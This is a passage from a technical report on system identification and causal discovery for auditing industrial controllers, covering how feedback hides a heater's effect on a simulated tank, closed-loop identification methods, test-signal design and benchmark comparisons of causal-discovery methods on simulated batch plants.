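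Steady-state gains are harder to estimate precisely than coefficients. With 400 samples, the 95% margin on the heater's coefficient of 0.5 is about 0.1, or a fifth of its size, while the margin on the gain of 5 is about 2.1, or more than two fifths. The formula for the gain divides by 1 − 0.9, so a small error in the 0.9 causes a large error in the gain. An estimate of 0.92 instead would raise the gain from 5 to 6.25.

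### "No effect" as an upper bound

The zero in the last row of the table needs more care than the other entries. No finite record yields an exact zero. For an input that does not depend on the other terms in the equation, the 95% margin on its coefficient is

1.96 × (standard deviation of the noise) / (standard deviation of the input × √N)

With unit-variance noise, unit-variance inputs and 400 samples, this comes to about 0.1, so the typical result for heater and level is 0 plus or minus 0.1. An effect of 0.1 is small next to the valve's 0.3, but the level keeps 0.95 of any deviation from one sample to the next, so the steady-state gain could be as large as 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2. The record is therefore compatible with a lasting effect of up to 2 in either direction, a third of the valve's. If the effect were that large, a heater left five units too high would move the level by 10, about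 three times its ordinary standard deviation. The bound of 2 also assumes that 0.95 is exact. The same 400 samples are compatible with 0.97, which would raise the bound to about 3.3.

An engineer would need sixteen times as many samples, or heater movements four times as large, to lower the bound from 2 to 0.5. Based on the record alone, an influence map should list the heater's effect on the level as "no more than 2 either way, for movements of about one unit". An engineer may have good physical reasons to write zero instead, since a heater adds no water. The engineer should then note on the map that the zero comes from knowledge of the tank and not from the record.

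### Effects that a linear fit can miss

This bound holds only if the equation has the right form. Suppose the heater is upstream and its heat arrives after four steps instead of one. In an ARX model that allows only a one-step delay, the heater's coefficient would be about zero, with the same narrow margin as before, although the true steady-state gain is still 5. The residuals would correlate at 0.45 with the heater power four steps earlier, so the residual check would detect the mistake. The usual remedy is to include a range of delays and find where the coefficients become distinguishable from zero. In a real plant, the dead time can also change. Water flowing at one metre per second takes a minute to pass through 60 metres of pipe, and at half the flow it takes two.

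Saturation, where an actuator reaches its limit and further commands change nothing, is harder to notice. If the heater already runs at full power, a controller can write higher values all day without warming the tank. A fit to that day's record shows no effect, even though cutting the power would cool the tank. Suppose instead that full power lies exactly at the normal setting, and the written values vary around it in a bell-shaped distribution. Half the commands then do nothing, and the fit gives a coefficient of 0.25 and a steady-state gain of 2.5, although the true gain is 5 for a cut and 0 for an increase. Least squares leaves no linear correlation between the residuals and the input, so the ordinary residual check passes. A plot of the residuals against heater power would show the bend, and distance correlation would detect it.

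Simple physics can solve some of these problems. Ljung gives an example very close to the tank, an immersion heater whose record contains voltage but not power. He says any linear model from voltage to temperature will fail, because the heat depends on the square of the voltage. One extra volt adds about twice as much power at 200 volts as at 100. If the analyst squares the voltage first, a linear model works. Ljung says this kind of thinking should take no more than ten minutes and high-school physics, and that many attempts at identification fail because people skip it.

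Other effects change with the operating region. The effect of running a second chiller reverses with the load, so one linear fit to the whole record could put it near zero. The standard method fits a separate linear model for each region and blends their predictions, with weights that depend on a measured quantity such as the load. Each model then has less data to fit. Splitting 400 samples evenly between two regions widens each margin by about 40%, which raises the bound on the heater's effect on the level from 2 to 2.8. The record gives no bound for a region that the plant never entered.

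Even a slight nonlinearity can distort the estimated steady-state gain. Ljung describes a system, y = u + 0.01u³, whose output depends only on the current input. For modest inputs, its gain is very nearly 1. Enqvist found a bounded input signal for which an output-error fit to this system gives a model with memory and a very high gain for slow changes in the input. An auditor who read the steady-state gain from that model would greatly overestimate the input's effect.

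### Models with a shared state

Writing a separate ARX equation for each of several hundred measurements is clumsy, because many of them respond to the same few things inside the plant. A state-space model describes those things once:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

The state x is what the plant retains from its past, and sensors may not measure all of it. For the tank, the state is just the temperature and the level. A has 0.9 and 0.95 on its diagonal, and B is the influence map.

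Subspace methods estimate such a model in one pass. They cut the record into overlapping stretches of past and future, find how many independent combinations of the past help predict the future, and take those combinations as the state. Least squares then gives the four matrices. Enqvist considers the approach particularly appealing for large systems with many inputs and outputs. The method assumes that the plant is linear and that the matrices stay the same throughout the record.

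Describing a plant's state in different coordinates changes A and B without changing the plant's behaviour, so an auditor cannot interpret the entries of these matrices one by one on a real plant. The gains are the same in any coordinates and are the entries of C(I − A)⁻¹B + D, where I is the identity matrix. For the tank, this matrix has rows (5, −2) and (0, 6), the same four gains as before.

A model can also fit the data well and still lack an important property of the real system. Sivaranjani and colleagues simulated a linear system that was passive, meaning roughly that it could not give out more energy than it had taken in, and fitted a linear model to its exact, noise-free output. The model reached a fit of 99.6% on test data but was not passive. They explain that infinitely many models with different parameters can reach the same level of fit on the same record. If a safety argument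 relies on such a property, somebody has to test the fitted model for it separately.

### Sparse equations

When straight lines are not enough, an analyst may still want an equation that an engineer can read. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, build one from a library of candidate terms. For the tank, the library might hold T, L, h and v, their squares, and products such as T × v. The method estimates how fast each measurement is changing and then looks for the few terms that explain the change, by minimising

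‖ẋ − Θ(x,u) ξ‖² + α ‖ξ‖₁

Here ẋ is the rate of change, Θ is the table of candidate terms and ξ holds their coefficients. The last part penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which drives most of them to zero and leaves a short equation. A squared term in that equation would reveal the immersion heater's voltage problem, and a product of load and chiller number would reveal an effect that changes sign.

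Brunton and colleagues tried this on a simulated population of predators and prey in which the input acted only through its square. They trained on 100 time units and tested on the next 100. Without measurement noise, the method recovered the right terms, with coefficients correct to the precision of the computer. When they left the input out, the same kind of regression produced an unstable model. In a second example, where the input was computed from the state by feedback, they needed to add a disturbance.

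The method assumes that the record contains the whole state, that only a few terms matter and that the library includes them. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017) calls a suitable library crucial. A library made up of a constant, the variables, their squares and their pairwise products has 15 terms for the tank's four variables and about 181,000 for a plant with 600 tags. *Nonlinear control of networked dynamical systems* (2020) warns that too many terms or too little data can prevent the algorithm from finding a usable model.

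An auditor should also be wary of missing terms. On the tank with white inputs, a penalty strong enough to delete coefficients smaller than 0.25 in magnitude would shrink the heater's warming effect to about half its true size and delete the valve's cooling effect of −0.2. A deleted term has no margin of error, so its absence is weaker evidence of no effect than an ARX interval around zero.

### Neural models

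Neural identification drops the list of candidate terms. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, start from a form in which a measurement may depend on all earlier inputs in any way:

y(t) = G(u(t−1), u(t−2), …) + noise

A network replaces G, and training minimises the mean squared error between measured and predicted outputs. This set-up still needs a persistently exciting input signal, because a more flexible model cannot make up for an input that did not vary.

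A trained network has no coefficient for the heater's effect on temperature, so the auditor has to raise h by one unit in simulation, hold it there, and measure how far T has moved once it settles. Repeating this at different loads and levels shows how the gain changes across operating regions, which a single linear model cannot show. Each estimate is only as good as the data near that operating point, and the network will produce one for an almost empty tank even if the record contains no data from those conditions.

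Building physical knowledge into the network can help. Sivaranjani and colleagues trained two networks on a simulated pendulum, and the one with energy conservation built in learned faster. A similar constraint could force a model of the tank to warm whenever the heater power rises. This may well improve the predictions, but the auditor then has to remember that the sign of the effect came from the constraint and not from the data. The model would show warming even if somebody had swapped two columns in the historian. At the chiller plants, a fixed sign for the second chiller would have been wrong.

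### When the size matters

A dependence test is enough for a first pass over 50,000 pairs of writable variables and measurements. It is also enough when any link would be unexpected, for instance when the drawings show that two units share no equipment but the record shows one responding to the other. An auditor who wants to dismiss a link needs the fitted size and its margin of error.

Questions about limits also require the size and timing of an effect. Suppose the tank must not get more than 15 degrees above normal and the controller can set the heater power as high as 4. A dependence test would confirm only that the heater affects the temperature, which is already known. With the gain of 5, a heater power of 4 eventually raises the temperature by 20 degrees on average. With the factor of 0.9, the temperature crosses the limit at the fourteenth step, so a safety system that takes twenty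 steps to react would be too late.

With 400 samples, though, the margin of error on the gain means the eventual rise could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 degrees, so the auditor could not say whether the controller can break the limit. The auditor would need roughly 1,150 samples to bring the lower end of that range up to 15 degrees.

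## Why does feedback hide real effects, and how can they be recovered?

So far, the heater and valve settings have mostly changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the tank. In a working plant, the controller changes them in response to what has just happened in the tank. When a draught cools the water, a good controller adds just enough heat to compensate, so the data historian records heater power that varies while the temperature stays steady. The record would look much the same if the heater had no effect and the temperature were naturally steady.

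### A controller whose output seems to do nothing

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated about the simplest controller there is. Its output O changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the setpoint R and the controlled measurement P, and P is the sum of O and a disturbance D:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

He held the setpoint at zero and let the disturbance wander smoothly on a time scale of about a second. The controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond. A run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

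| Pair | Direct link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output O and measurement P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and measurement P | yes | 0.043 |
| Output O and disturbance D | none | −0.999 |

Kennaway estimates that correlations below about 0.05 in such a run are indistinguishable from zero. P therefore looks unrelated to both the disturbance D and the output, although it is directly linked to each, while D and the output look almost perfectly related despite having no direct link. The output mirrors D because the controller holds P steady by cancelling D's effect, even though it senses only P.

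The first zero correlation follows partly from a mathematical identity. A quantity that ends where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change, and in this system P sets the rate of change of O. Anyone who compared P with the change in O would find a perfect relation, but that relation is the control rule, and the effect of O on P would stay hidden.

Delayed correlations don't help much either. Kennaway added a transport delay between the output and the measurement and found nearly the same pattern, even when he shifted the series to allow for the delay. Measuring the disturbance completely would solve the problem, because P is exactly O plus D. But when he left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured part fell to 0.132. The unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the variation in P, and a better controller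 would have made that ratio larger.

### The tank under tight control

On the tank, keep the valve at v = 0 and let the controller set the heater by the rule h(t) = −1.8 T(t). For every degree above normal, it takes off 1.8 units of power. The temperature equation becomes

T(t+1) = 0.9 T(t) + 0.5 × (−1.8 T(t)) + noise = noise

The heater cancels the part of each temperature deviation that would otherwise carry over to the next step. This reduces the temperature's standard deviation from 2.3 to 1. No control rule could reduce it further, because the remaining noise arrives after the controller has acted.

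This hides the heater's effect from the auditor. T(t+1) is fresh noise, so it has no correlation with h(t), even though the heater's true steady-state gain is 5. Conditioning on T(t) made the effects easier to detect in open loop, but here T(t) completely determines h(t), so conditioning leaves no variation in h(t) to test. Granger causality and transfer entropy fail for the same reason, because the heater adds no information to the prediction.

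An auditor who ignores the delay and regresses temperature on heater power at the same moment gets a perfect fit with a slope of −0.56, as if heating cooled the tank. This slope is 1/(−1.8), the reciprocal of the gain in the control rule.

A gentler controller would mislead the auditor at least as much. Under the rule h = −T, 40% of each temperature deviation remains at the next step. Regressing the next temperature on heater power alone therefore gives a coefficient of −0.4, a strong and highly significant effect with the wrong sign.

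Fitting the full equation T(t+1) = a T(t) + b h(t) doesn't settle the matter. Under the tight rule, the right-hand side is (a − 1.8b) T(t), and the data require only that this factor be zero. Every pair with a = 1.8b fits equally well:

| a | b | What the model would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | the true tank |
| 0 | 0 | the heater does nothing and the tank has no memory |
| −0.9 | −0.5 | heating cools the tank |

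All of these models leave the same clean residuals, and fresh data from the same loop would not distinguish them, so the checks that revealed a missing heater in open loop pass here. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows more generally that for a first-order process under a fixed proportional rule, all the parameter estimates along a line fit equally well, however much data is collected.

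### Coincidence, design or time scale

The zero correlation on the tank depends on 1.8 being exactly 0.9/0.5. The usual defense of faithfulness, that coefficients have zero probability of cancelling exactly, is weak when somebody is aiming for the cancellation. *When Dependence Disappears* cites a 2013 argument by Andersen that systems which maintain an equilibrium are disproportionately likely to have coefficients near the balanced values. An engineer who tunes the tank for the steadiest temperature is looking for 1.8, and a slightly different value would hardly help the auditor. At 1.7, the correlation between the heater and the next temperature is −0.05, which has the wrong sign and takes about 3,100 samples to detect.

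Kennaway goes further and concludes that no causal method that relies on faithfulness applies to control systems. He calls the failure of faithfulness robust because his controller doesn't need exact tuning, only a response much faster than the disturbance.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such failures are widespread and that the probability-zero argument does not cover them, but considers them harmless. The example is the Watt governor, a spinning device that closes a steam engine's throttle when the engine runs too fast. A brief change in workload affects the speed at once, but the speed a hundred time steps later is independent of it. Weinberger argues that a model of the short run should include this effect and a model of the settled engine should leave it out, because a brief change in workload is not a cause of the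 long-run speed.

This argument is persuasive as philosophy, but it doesn't help an auditor much. A model of the settled system describes the plant and the controller together, and it holds only while the controller keeps working properly. The auditor wants to know how the heater would affect the tank if the controller wrote a different output. Moving to a shorter time scale would reveal this only if the historian recorded data at that scale, and under the rule h = −1.8T the correction is complete by the next sample.

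*When Dependence Disappears* points out that effects that change sign between states, like the second chiller's, can average out over a long record even without a controller or fine tuning. Splitting the record by state would help with the chiller but not with the tank, where the heater has the same effect in every state and the rule always hides it.

### A second rule breaks the tie

What the record lacks is heater movement that the present temperature does not determine. A change of rule can supply it. Suppose the controller runs for a while with h = −T instead. The factor on T(t) is now a − b, and the data put it at 0.4. Together with the first rule, that makes two equations:

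a − 1.8b = 0

a − b = 0.4

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.8b = 0.4, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. This recovers the heater's effect without any experiment on the heater. Pelckmans shows that the answer is unique whenever the two proportional rules differ. If the historian holds both the temperatures and the heater powers, the auditor doesn't need to know the rules, because an ordinary regression on the combined record gives the same result.

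Using two rules has moderate drawbacks. With 200 steps under each rule, the 95% margin on the heater's coefficient is about 0.24, compared with 0.1 for 400 steps of open-loop data with unit heater movements. The temperature's variance is also 19% higher while the gentler rule runs. The method requires the tank to behave the same way in both periods. If the operators introduced the second rule on the day they insulated the tank, the two equations would have different values of a and could not be solved together.

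One fixed rule can be enough if it is complicated. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for a linear, noise-free controller with no outside signal. A version on the tank is a controller that reads the temperature one step late, h(t) = −0.6 T(t−1). The data then follow

T(t+1) = 0.9 T(t) − 0.3 T(t−1) + noise

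and dividing −0.3 by −0.6 gives the heater's 0.5. But this works only if the auditor is sure that the earlier temperature affects the tank solely through the heater. If the tank's own memory might reach back two steps, the −0.3 could belong to the tank, and the tie returns.

Learned controllers raise the same issue in another form, because their rules are usually curved. If h is a curved function of T and the tank's response is linear, the curvature separates the two coefficients. If the tank's response might also be curved, an auditor can't separate them this way, because the record contains only one heater power for each temperature. In both forms of the issue, an assumption about the plant, rather than an experiment, separates the coefficients.

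### Adding a test signal

The more dependable remedy is to add a small test signal r to whatever the controller writes:

h(t) = −1.8 T(t) + r(t)

Let r be white, independent of everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The temperature becomes

T(t+1) = 0.5 r(t) + noise

The controller cannot hide this effect, because r(t) reaches it only through the temperature that r(t) has already changed. The test signal has a correlation of about 0.1 with the next temperature. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 790 samples, or about 13 hours at one step a minute. The temperature's variance rises by 1%, from 1 to 1.01. An alarm set at three degrees above normal would sound about 1.42 times in every thousand steps instead of 1.35.

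Recording the test signal r separately makes the analysis much easier. Total heater power h(t) has a correlation of only 0.011 with the next temperature, because the controller causes almost all of the variation in power, and detecting a correlation that small would take about 66,000 samples. If r was not recorded, the auditor can still get the full benefit by including both h(t) and the current temperature T(t) in the regression, which removes the controller's contribution.

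Doubling the signal's size reduces the requirement to about 200 samples and raises the temperature's variance by 4%. Either sample size is only enough to show that the heater has an effect. With 790 samples and the smaller signal, the estimate of the coefficient is 0.5 plus or minus 0.35. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 takes about 9,600 samples, or nearly a week at one step a minute.

The steady-state gain, b/(1 − a), is even harder to estimate. Data from the closed loop determine a − 1.8b very precisely, so any error in b carries over into a. An estimate of 0.4 for b gives 0.72 for a and a gain of 1.4, while an estimate of 0.55 for b gives 0.99 for a and a gain of 55. A week of small random nudges under this controller would give the auditor a decent estimate of the heater's immediate effect but almost no information about its lasting one. An audit that needs the lasting effect has to use slower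 and larger movements, or a looser control rule during the test.

### Direct, indirect and joint methods

If the data vary enough (persistent excitation), an analyst can choose among three families of methods, which differ mainly in what the analyst must know beforehand.

The direct method ignores the feedback and fits the plant's equation to h and T as if the data came from an open loop. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, showed that prediction-error fitting, applied directly, gives correct estimates in a number of feedback cases. They wrote that the direct method had caused confusion because certain common methods fail under feedback. The direct method works on the tank because the noise in T(t+1) arrives after the controller has written h(t), so the two are independent.

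Gustavsson and colleagues also found that feedback need not make the estimates less accurate, and that the best possible experiment may require it. In open loop, with the tank's valve at rest, unit heater movements give the temperature a variance of about 6.6. Under the tight rule, a test signal can have a standard deviation of 4.7 without exceeding that variance. With 400 samples, that signal would shrink the margin on the heater's coefficient from 0.1 to about 0.02, provided the heater can move that far.

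The direct method's great advantage is that it needs no knowledge of the controller. In *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, Anderson and Gevers (1982) consider feedback whose rule nobody can write down, such as a manual operator's, and point out that the direct method allows that rule to vary over time.

Its weakness is coloured noise, meaning noise that carries over from one step to the next. Suppose half of each disturbance from a draught persists into the following step. By then the controller has already reacted to the original disturbance, so its action and the remaining noise are no longer independent. Even with the small test signal running, a fit with one past temperature now estimates the tank's coefficient as about 1.4 instead of 0.9, which describes a tank that heats up without limit on its own. The same mistake in open loop would give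 0.96.

A better noise model removes this bias. If the equation includes two past temperatures and two past heater powers, the estimated coefficients are 1.4 and −0.45 for the temperatures and 0.5 and −0.25 for the heater. The gain is then (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 1.4 + 0.45) = 5, the correct value. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, analyse how to set up the noise model so that the bias disappears. According to Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, the bias is also small when feedback causes little of the input's variation, or when the input is large compared with the noise. Neither condition holds for the tank, where noise fed back through the controller accounts for about 98% of the heater's variance.

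Fitting by simulation error, the output-error criterion, is riskier in closed loop. In open loop it finds the right plant whatever the colour of the noise. But on the tank with the tight rule and the small test signal, it would estimate the heater's lasting gain at about 0.006 instead of 5, even with the original white noise. Enqvist shows the problem with 10,000 samples from a first-order process under a proportional-integral controller. An output-error model of the right order was biased, while an ARX model with 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was fairly accurate and improved when simplified to first order.

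The indirect method avoids the noise problem by starting from the test signal r, which disturbances cannot influence. The analyst first fits the effect of r on T with the loop running, which is an ordinary open-loop problem, and then removes the controller's contribution algebraically. For the tank, the first step gives coefficients of 0.5 on r(t) and 0 on T(t). The controller subtracts 1.8 units of power per degree, so the tank's own coefficient on T(t) is 0 + 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

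The accuracy of that second stage depends on how well the analyst knows the controller. If the documents gave the rule as h = −1.6T, the same data would yield a factor of 0.8 and a gain of 2.5, half the true value. Enqvist warns that any error in the controller's equation, including an omitted actuator limit, has this kind of effect. But such a limit helps the direct method, provided the historian stores the power the heater actually delivered, because a heater stuck at its maximum no longer responds to the temperature.

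Joint input-output methods treat the heater power and the temperature as two outputs of one system, driven by noise and by the test signal r if there is one. In the two-stage version, the analyst first estimates the part of the heater power that comes from r. On the tank, that part is r(t) − 0.9 r(t−1), which combines the signal itself with the controller's reaction to it one step later. Fitting the temperature to this part alone is again an open-loop problem, and it recovers 0.9 and 0.5 even if the analyst doesn't know the controller's rule.

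| | Direct | Indirect | Joint, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must know the controller | no | yes, accurately | no |
| Must have recorded the test signal or setpoint | no | yes | yes |
| Must model the noise correctly | yes | no | no |
| Typical accuracy when its conditions hold | best | lower | lower |

Some joint methods need no outside signal and recover the control rule along with the plant. Anderson and Gevers note that these methods require a controller that is linear, stays the same and has some noise of its own. Many learned controllers fail at least the first condition. For an auditor who can add a test signal but cannot get a reliable description of the controller, the natural choice is to use both the direct method, with a flexible noise model, and the two-stage method. A disagreement between their results would be a warning that the noise model is wrong.

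### Neural models of plants in closed loop

Real plants are nonlinear, so researchers have started to combine these ideas with neural networks. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extends a method that Boroujeni and colleagues presented a year earlier. Its model of the plant joins a trainable network to an exact copy of the controller that was running during data collection. In the indirect version, the network learns how the closed loop responds to the test signal, and the copy of the controller then converts this response into a model of the plant. This construction guarantees that the controller would stabilize any plant model the method produces, as it stabilizes the real plant.

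They tested it on two simulated systems. The first was an unstable process with one state, where a small deviation more than triples at every step unless the controller intervenes. In 40 training runs, the indirect method reproduced the instability. Both direct methods returned stable models every time. In a quarter of the runs, a standard neural network fitted directly gave a model that the actual controller could not stabilise.

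The second system was a robot moving on a plane. Meroi and colleagues scored the models on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and zero is no better than guessing the average. When they raised the coloured measurement noise from 0.1 to 2, the direct version of their method fell from 82.9 to −7.0 and the indirect version from 86.7 to 60.9. With a weak test signal and no noise, the direct version scored −28 in open loop, even though it passed the closed-loop regulation test. The tank model with a = b = 0 has the same defect, since it predicts normal operation perfectly but is useless for anything else. An auditor should therefore not accept a plant model just because it reproduces ordinary operating data.

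The indirect results depend on conditions that may be hard to meet in a plant. The analyst has to know the controller, design the test signal and record it. In the chiller trials, "the controller" would have to include the hand-written heuristic for the number of chillers and any changes the building management system made to each action before it reached the equipment. The guarantee also requires that a small change in the readings cause at most a proportionate change in the commands, which isn't true of a controller that switches whole machines on and off. Even when these conditions hold, Meroi and colleagues claim full convergence to the true plant only for linear systems. In nonlinear systems, there is still a bias that shrinks with the square of the noise. So far the evidence comes from small simulated systems under controllers with one-line formulas.

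### Steps, random signals and setpoints

Engineers can create the movement these methods need in several ways. The simplest is a step test. With the controller switched off, an engineer raises the heater by 2 units and waits. The temperature climbs by 10 degrees on average, and averaging over 100 time steps after it settles gives a gain of 5, with a margin of error of about 1. But during the test the tank runs 10 degrees warm against a limit of 15, and it still has its ordinary uncontrolled swings on top of that.

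With the controller on, adding the same 2 units to its commands raises the temperature by only 1 degree, because the controller removes nine tenths of the extra power. The gain is still the ratio of the two lasting changes, 1 degree for 0.2 units. But a shift of 0.2 is hard to measure when the heater's power constantly swings by 1.8. After 5,000 steps, the gain could still be anywhere from about 4 to 7. A closed-loop step test disrupts the process less than an open-loop one, but takes longer.

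A pseudo-random signal switches between two values, such as +0.2 and −0.2, in an order that looks random but is fixed in advance by the engineer. It never goes beyond those values, whereas a bell-shaped signal with the same standard deviation would occasionally reach 0.6. Because the sequence resembles nothing else in the plant, the analyst can isolate its effect even when other things are changing. Fast switching reveals immediate effects and delays. To reveal lasting effects, the signal must hold each value long enough for the plant to respond, which makes it more like a series of step tests.

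Setpoint changes reach the heater through the controller. If the rule is h = −1.8(T − s), where s is the temperature setpoint, then a random variation of about a ninth of a degree in s has the same effect as the small test signal. In Kennaway's simulations, letting the setpoint vary as much as the disturbance raised the correlation between the output and the controlled measurement from 0.002 to 0.718. Operators change setpoints all the time, so they may accept such a test more readily than a signal added to a valve. In a plant with many loops, the engineer may not have to move every setpoint. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (2010) establishes this for linear controllers that don't change, and its examples have two inputs and two outputs.

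Intervening on the measurement itself is usually a mistake. In Kennaway's example, a candle next to a room thermostat cools the rest of the room because the thermostat turns down the furnace. An investigator who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a candle sensor in the furnace. But the same behaviour can also reveal a control loop that the drawings omit. The auditor has probably found one if a valve elsewhere moves whenever something happens that should disturb a measurement but doesn't.

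### Past changes as natural experiments

A historian with years of data contains thousands of changes that somebody made by hand. The auditor can use them without running new tests, and some are as good as an experiment. To identify those, the auditor has to find out why somebody made each change. Suppose an operator adds 2 units of heater power whenever a cold delivery is about to lower the temperature by one degree. The extra heat raises the temperature by the same amount, so the record shows no change after any of these adjustments. If the historian has no tag for the deliveries, no statistical method can distinguish this heater from one that does nothing.

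The useful changes are those whose timing did not depend on the plant's state. The chiller trials are close to ideal because the calendar determined which of the two controllers ran each day. They applied the two-rule remedy to a real plant, except that one of the rules kept changing. The learned controller's occasional exploratory actions add variation, but these depended partly on the plant's state, so the auditor would have to include that state in the regression.

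The Yokkaichi historian also holds data on the same two valves under two rules, operators' adjustments before the switch in January 2022 and direct control after it. This comparison is weaker because the switch happened only once, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed that winter. The six months before the switch, when operators typed in the recommendations they accepted, are harder to interpret than they seem, because an operator may have rejected a recommendation over something visible in the plant that no sensor recorded.

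### What the plant and its operators will allow

A test signal must not push any measurement past a limit, trip an interlock or spoil the product. Engineers can reduce these risks by starting with a very small signal, increasing it in stages and agreeing beforehand which readings will end the test. They should keep the alarms and safety systems active throughout and record both the value the controller sent and the value that reached the equipment.

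The operators also have to agree to the test. If nobody has explained it to them, they may want to interrupt it, just as the Yokkaichi operators asked to stop the AI. If they instead corrected for it without telling anyone, they would become a second controller with an unknown rule, and the test would measure the plant and the operators together. Telling them when the test signal will run and how large it will be, and giving them an easy way to stop it, protects both the plant and the data.

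Auditors should run some tests in a simulator. Nobody should leave a real heater stuck at full power to see how hot the tank gets, and an engineer cannot switch off the controller of an unstable process to run a step test. A simulator allows both tests, with as many samples as the auditor wants. But it can show only the effects that somebody built into it, so a simulator built without the valve's cooling effect would never reveal that effect.

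A simulator is more trustworthy for trying out a test before running it on the plant. The auditor can connect the real controller to the simulator, add the planned test signal and check whether the chosen method recovers the simulator's known influence map. If 10,000 steps of a small signal fail to recover the heater's gain of 5 in the simulator, as they would on the tank under the tight rule, the engineers can redesign the test before they ask an operator to accept a week of it.

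## How well do the methods work on industrial data?

An auditor can test a method on a simulator because the right answer is known, which is rarely true of a real plant. Researchers who test causal discovery on industrial data therefore either simulate a plant or compare the result with a reference graph that engineers draw from their knowledge of the equipment. The two standard scores are precision, the share of the reported links that appear in the reference graph, and recall, the share of the reference graph's links that the method reported.

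### 1,190 simulated plants

*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) compares eight methods on simulated batch plants, where operators fill a vessel, process the contents, empty it and start again. Each method has to find the direct causes of one target, such as product quality, in a plant with 20 or 40 recorded variables. The benchmark has 119 configurations, each with its own mix of difficulties, and ten simulated plants for each configuration.

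The average plant had 2.6 direct causes of the target. It also had 6.8 ancestors, which affect the target only through other recorded variables, and 2.5 descendants, which the target affects. The remaining 9.8 candidates were siblings, which share a hidden cause with a direct cause but have no effect on the target. Only direct causes counted as correct, so a list picked at random would have had a precision of 13%. Lift is a method's precision divided by that of a random list, so a lift of 1 is no better than guessing.

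Five of the methods are new here. PC is the older algorithm behind PCMCI+ and ignores time order. VARLiNGAM and DYNOTEARS each fit one set of linear equations to all the variables together. DoubleML uses machine learning to estimate each candidate's effect, adjusting for the others. SpaceTime searches for the set of causes that gives the most compact description of the data. The last two columns of the table cover the 230 plants that combined several difficulties.

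| Method | Lift | Variables listed | True cause first | True cause first, combined difficulties | Nothing listed, combined difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.1 | 16.9 | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| Granger | 1.7 | 13.7 | 79% | 48% | 31% |
| PC | 2.3 | 4.5 | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| VARLiNGAM | 2.3 | 7.6 | 66% | 12% | 10% |
| PCMCI+ | 5.3 | 2.4 | 78% | 41% | 31% |
| DoubleML | 5.5 | 2.2 | 67% | 19% | 67% |
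| SpaceTime | 5.9 | 1.1 | 63% | 41% | 13% |
| DYNOTEARS | 7.3 | 0.4 | 28% | 1% | 99% |

DYNOTEARS has the highest lift because it listed nothing on 72% of all plants, and almost everything it did list was correct. With thresholds ten times lower, it ranked a true cause first on 85% of plants, slightly more often than PCMCI+.

Granger causality has a low lift, but its top-ranked candidate is a true cause as often as that of PCMCI+. It lists too many other candidates because Ziletti's version tests each one against the target without accounting for the rest, and with thousands of samples even a faint indirect dependence is statistically significant. Keeping only the three strongest candidates raises its precision from 21% to 49%. PCMCI+ also depends on its threshold. Moving from a 5% to a 0.1% significance level raises its precision from 69% to 89%, but the share of plants where it lists no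 causes rises from 10% to 30%.

In Stein and colleagues' TCD-Arena, unlike in these results, a Granger-type regression did better than PCMCI+. This may be because that regression conditioned on all the variables, which Ziletti's Granger test does not do, and the systems were much smaller. Lift also exaggerates the differences between methods, since it penalises long lists. When Ziletti scored how well each method ranked all the candidates, correlation scored 0.61, Granger 0.69 and PCMCI+ 0.81, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.24.

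### What makes a plant difficult

The plants with combined difficulties had weaker causes, stronger hidden common causes and stronger links among the other variables. In just over half of them, the causes affected the target only in pairs, as when temperature matters only if enough raw material is present. PCMCI+ named a true cause first on 41% of these plants, listed no causes on 31%, and made a wrong first choice on the other 28%. Granger named a true cause first on 48%, which is not clearly better because the margins of error are 16 percentage points for PCMCI+ and 23 for Granger.

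The empty lists matter most to an auditor. Each of these plants had at least one variable that directly affected the target, so an auditor who took an empty list to mean "no effect" would have been wrong every time.

Ziletti also varied the difficulties one at a time, with ten plants for each setting:

- When the causes explained only a tenth of the target's variation, correlation put a descendant first on all ten plants. Granger and PCMCI+, which use time order, were each right on eight.
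- When sensor error made up half of each reading's variance, the precision of PCMCI+ fell from 79% to 47%.
- When each cause acted in only one of two unrecorded product grades, PCMCI+ still named a true cause first every time, but its precision fell to 63%.
- With 25 batches instead of 200, PCMCI+ named a true cause first on seven plants instead of ten.

Averaging had a smaller effect. The methods received averages over blocks of time, usually 32 steps long, much as a plant historian would store them. At that resolution, a linear test could not separate 9% of the wrong candidates from the real causes, compared with 2% at a resolution of four steps. That 9% accounted for about a third of PCMCI+'s wrong selections.

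### A control loop that hides very little

Ziletti's control loop did surprisingly little harm, given that feedback can completely hide a heater's effect. The loop holds one of the target's direct causes near its setpoint, but even when control was tightest, PCMCI+ ranked a true cause first on all ten plants.

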